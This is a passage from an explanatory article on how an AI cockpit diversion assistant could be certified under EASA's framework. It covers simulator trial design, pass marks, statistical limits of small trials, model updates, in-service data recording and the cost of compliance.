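- Medium: the same, plus wind, usable runway length and fuel on arrival.
- Long: the same, plus the reasons for the order, the model's confidence and the airports it rejected.

The three versions can be ordered in six ways, and five crews follow each order, so practice and tiredness affect all versions equally. Each version comes with eight diversions. The crew has ten minutes to decide in four of them and two minutes in the other four, when it must also deal with a technical fault and a call from the controller. These were added because Boeing's tests of MCAS left out competing alerts.

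One of the eight recommendations in each set is wrong, and it is always among the last three. The recommended airport may have a closed runway, a crosswind above the aircraft's limit or no night service. The researchers rotate these errors between the versions. For each version, half the crews get the wrong advice in a normal case and half in an urgent one. The crew can always find the fact that exposes the error in the cockpit, but may have to look further with the short version.

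In total, each version gets 210 good recommendations and 30 wrong ones. The applicant and EASA could agree on these illustrative pass marks beforehand:

| Measure | Pass mark for one version |
|---|---|
| Critical errors, in which a crew follows wrong advice past the last safe moment to correct it | None in 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected before the aircraft turns | At least 27 of 30 |
| Good advice accepted, or replaced by an equally safe choice | At least 200 of 210 |
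| Urgent decisions made within two minutes | At least 114 of 120 |
| Urgent cases that both pilots rate 6 or better on the Bedford scale | At least 108 of 120 |
| Radio calls missed | No higher a rate than with today's equipment |

If several versions of the explanation pass, the applicant uses the shortest. This rule lets others check how the applicant made EASA's trade-off between detail and effort. If crews catch enough wrong advice only with the long version, but take too long to read it, no version passes and the designers have to design a better medium one.

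One recommendation in eight is wrong in the trial, far more than a crew would meet in service, and a crew that has caught one will be on its guard. The applicant should therefore report the results for each crew's first wrong recommendation separately. There are 30 of these, ten for each version. If crews catch 60% of the first ones and 95% of the later ones, 60% is the better guide to an ordinary flight.

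The trial is also too small to separate similar versions. Suppose nine crews accept the wrong advice with the short display and three with the medium one. If two crews are wrong with both, seven are wrong only with the short display and one only with the medium. An exact test on those eight crews gives p ≈ 0.07, which is above the usual 5% threshold even though the error rate is two-thirds lower with the medium display.

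### What 30 runs without an error prove

Suppose the medium version passes with no critical error in 30 independent runs. The highest true error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which 30 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

In other words, crews might still make a critical error in almost one in ten such cases. A lower bound requires many more runs:

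| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the urgent cases taken alone, because only 15 of the 30 wrong recommendations for each version occur in urgent cases. Runs also have to be independent. If ten crews fly three runs each and results from the same crew are moderately correlated (0.5), the 30 runs provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones.

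Testing three versions also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A version with a true critical error rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a critical error. With three such versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 12%, if their results are independent. A second trial of the chosen version, with new crews, would guard against this.

No realistic trial can therefore establish that a critical error is rare enough, and the rest of the case has to come from elsewhere. As a rough illustration, suppose that the model is wrong once in 200 recommendations, that crews need a recommendation once in 400 flights and that a flight lasts two hours. With the upper bound from the trial, the rate is:

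0.095 × 1/200 × 1/400 ÷ 2 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

EASA's safety guidance allows a failure with "hazardous" effects about once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per flight hour). The assistant's rate would be six times that limit. An independent check that stopped nine out of ten wrong recommendations would reduce the rate to 6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

This calculation shows which evidence the case depends on, though EASA doesn't require a probability for crew error and wouldn't accept this calculation as one. Learning assurance has to support the figure of one in 200. Engineering analysis has to show that the check uses different data. Task analysis has to show that the trial included the worst cases, and airline records have to support the estimate of how often crews divert. If the model errs mostly in fog, when crews are also busiest, multiplying the averages gives too low a result.

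A one-day trial can't show how crews behave after a year with the assistant. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months, to see how reliance develops. That would be expensive, but bringing a small group of crews back every few weeks could show whether they check the assistant less each time.

### Matching the evidence to the AI level and the risk

Few tools warrant a trial of this size. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, and Issue 02 has a chapter on adjusting its objectives accordingly. The AI level mainly determines which questions the applicant has to answer, and the risk determines how strong the answers must be.

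A function that automatically sends the airline a list of passengers with missed connections could be at Level 2A, but a mistake would cause annoyance and little danger, so a bench test with a few pilots would be enough. A traffic display at Level 1A makes no decisions, but if it fails to show a nearby aircraft, the two aircraft could collide. It should therefore be tested in a simulator trial that measures whether pilots keep looking out of the window.

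EASA proposes that when approved organisations use AI tools in their own work, a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. A pilot's check of cockpit advice is independent only if it uses a source other than the model's own data, such as the current weather received by radio. A quick look at a display that repeats the model's data is not enough, though applicants will be tempted to make the same argument for cockpit advice because the pilot verifies it.

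### Updates that change behaviour

Under NPA 2025-07, a certified system may not learn in service. EASA told Halldale that learning has to happen offline and that updates need a controlled and documented change process.

A more accurate model can still cause problems for its users. Suppose the old model was wrong in 10 of 2,000 test cases and the new one is wrong in 6, including 5 that the old model got right. The update reduces the error rate by 40%, but crews who learned to distrust the assistant in fog have not been told that they now need to watch for errors in strong winds instead.

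The applicant can start by running the old and new models on every case from the trial. If all the recommendations and explanations stay the same, the earlier evidence probably still holds. If some rankings change, pilots should review those cases, and the airline should tell its crews what has changed. An update that changes the explanations, the division of tasks or the assistant's authority needs a new trial of the parts it affects. Small updates can add up, so each comparison should include the version from the original trial as well as the last release.

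### Recording data under EXP-09

The records that EXP-09 requires have two uses: investigators need them after an accident, and the operator needs them to notice problems before one. For the diversion assistant, a useful record would include:

- the version of the model
- its inputs and the age of each
- the ranking and confidence it produced
- what the screen actually displayed, including any warnings
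- what the crew selected, and when

Designers could easily forget the fourth item. Suppose the assistant calculated that Lyon's report was too old, but another window covered the warning. A record of only the calculation would make the crew look careless.

EASA also expects organisations to define measurable indicators and detect deviations in service. Detection is slow when errors are rare. In 1,000 recommendations, a model that errs once in 200 would make about five errors. If its error rate doubled, it would make about ten, but a model with the old rate would also make ten or more about 3% of the time. An airline with 400 flights a day, of which one diverts on average, would need nearly three years to collect 1,000 recommendations.

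Running the model in the background on every flight, without showing crews its recommendations, would produce that many in three days. The airline could then compare each recommendation with the weather that followed. This tests the model but not the crews, so the airline would need other evidence about how crews use it. If crews accept more of the recommendations and decide faster, they may be checking them less.

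Pilots have reasons to be wary of such records. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association demands that pilots' data be protected from punitive and commercial use, and wants airlines to obtain collective consent. Kirwan describes a legal trap in which a court could ask a pilot why they followed faulty advice or, after a different accident, why they ignored good advice. A record of every click would be evidence in both cases. An airline could monitor trends without names and let only investigators see individual records. Without an agreement of this kind, pilots may avoid using the assistant, and the monitoring data would be of little use.

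### Cost, vagueness and judgement

EASA has not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07, so the debate is easier to follow in the press. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that experts warn adapting to the framework may require significant investment. Companies are also assessing whether the costs could slow development.

The concern is reasonable. The trial above would take up a simulator for about 30 days and 60 pilots for a day each, not counting any retest. A large manufacturer could absorb that in an aircraft programme, but for a start-up with one advisory tool it could determine whether the product gets made. EASA replies in Halldale that low-risk applications can advance faster while the most critical uses face stronger measures. Lanzi and colleagues add that early attention to certification could prevent duplicate work and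 late redesigns. Neither source gives figures, so the savings are unproven.

The European Cockpit Association, however, wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system and warns against granting it even limited operational authority. EASA agrees that AI cannot lower safety expectations, although its Level 2B gives a system some authority. Cheaper approval therefore has to come from simpler tools and shared evidence. For example, several small companies could use one set of simulator scenarios and one group of pilots.

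The objection that the requirements are vague is harder to answer, because Lanzi and colleagues found a lack of standard methods and AI-specific indicators. In Halldale's article, the regulatory team at CAE, a training company, defends keeping the requirements general because they have to work for any technology and across all of aviation. That is a good reason to keep numbers out of the rule itself, but EASA could still publish worked examples with pass marks in the means of compliance.

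Assessors will always have to judge some things, such as whether a hesitation was an error or a sensible pause. An applicant can reduce the effect of this on the results by defining a critical error before the trial and having two assessors classify each run separately, using the flight path and cockpit sound, without knowing which display the crew had. If they often disagree, the definition is too loose. Judgement about what to test is harder to control, and an early agreement with the authority helps most there.

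### Approvals by late 2026

EASA has not publicly named any machine-learning function that it has approved for pilots or controllers. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework would enable a first Level 1 certification in 2025. In September 2026, EASA still said the industry was exploring assistance to aircrew and controllers, and the cockpit tool Ryan reported on that month was a competition finalist.

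Some learned tools may already be in use without such an announcement. National authorities approve many changes to air traffic systems, and EASA advises authorities to find out where safety-related activities already use AI.

Approvals at higher levels are expected much later. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approval at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050. Mitchell's account is second-hand, and EASA is already writing detailed specifications for Level 2.
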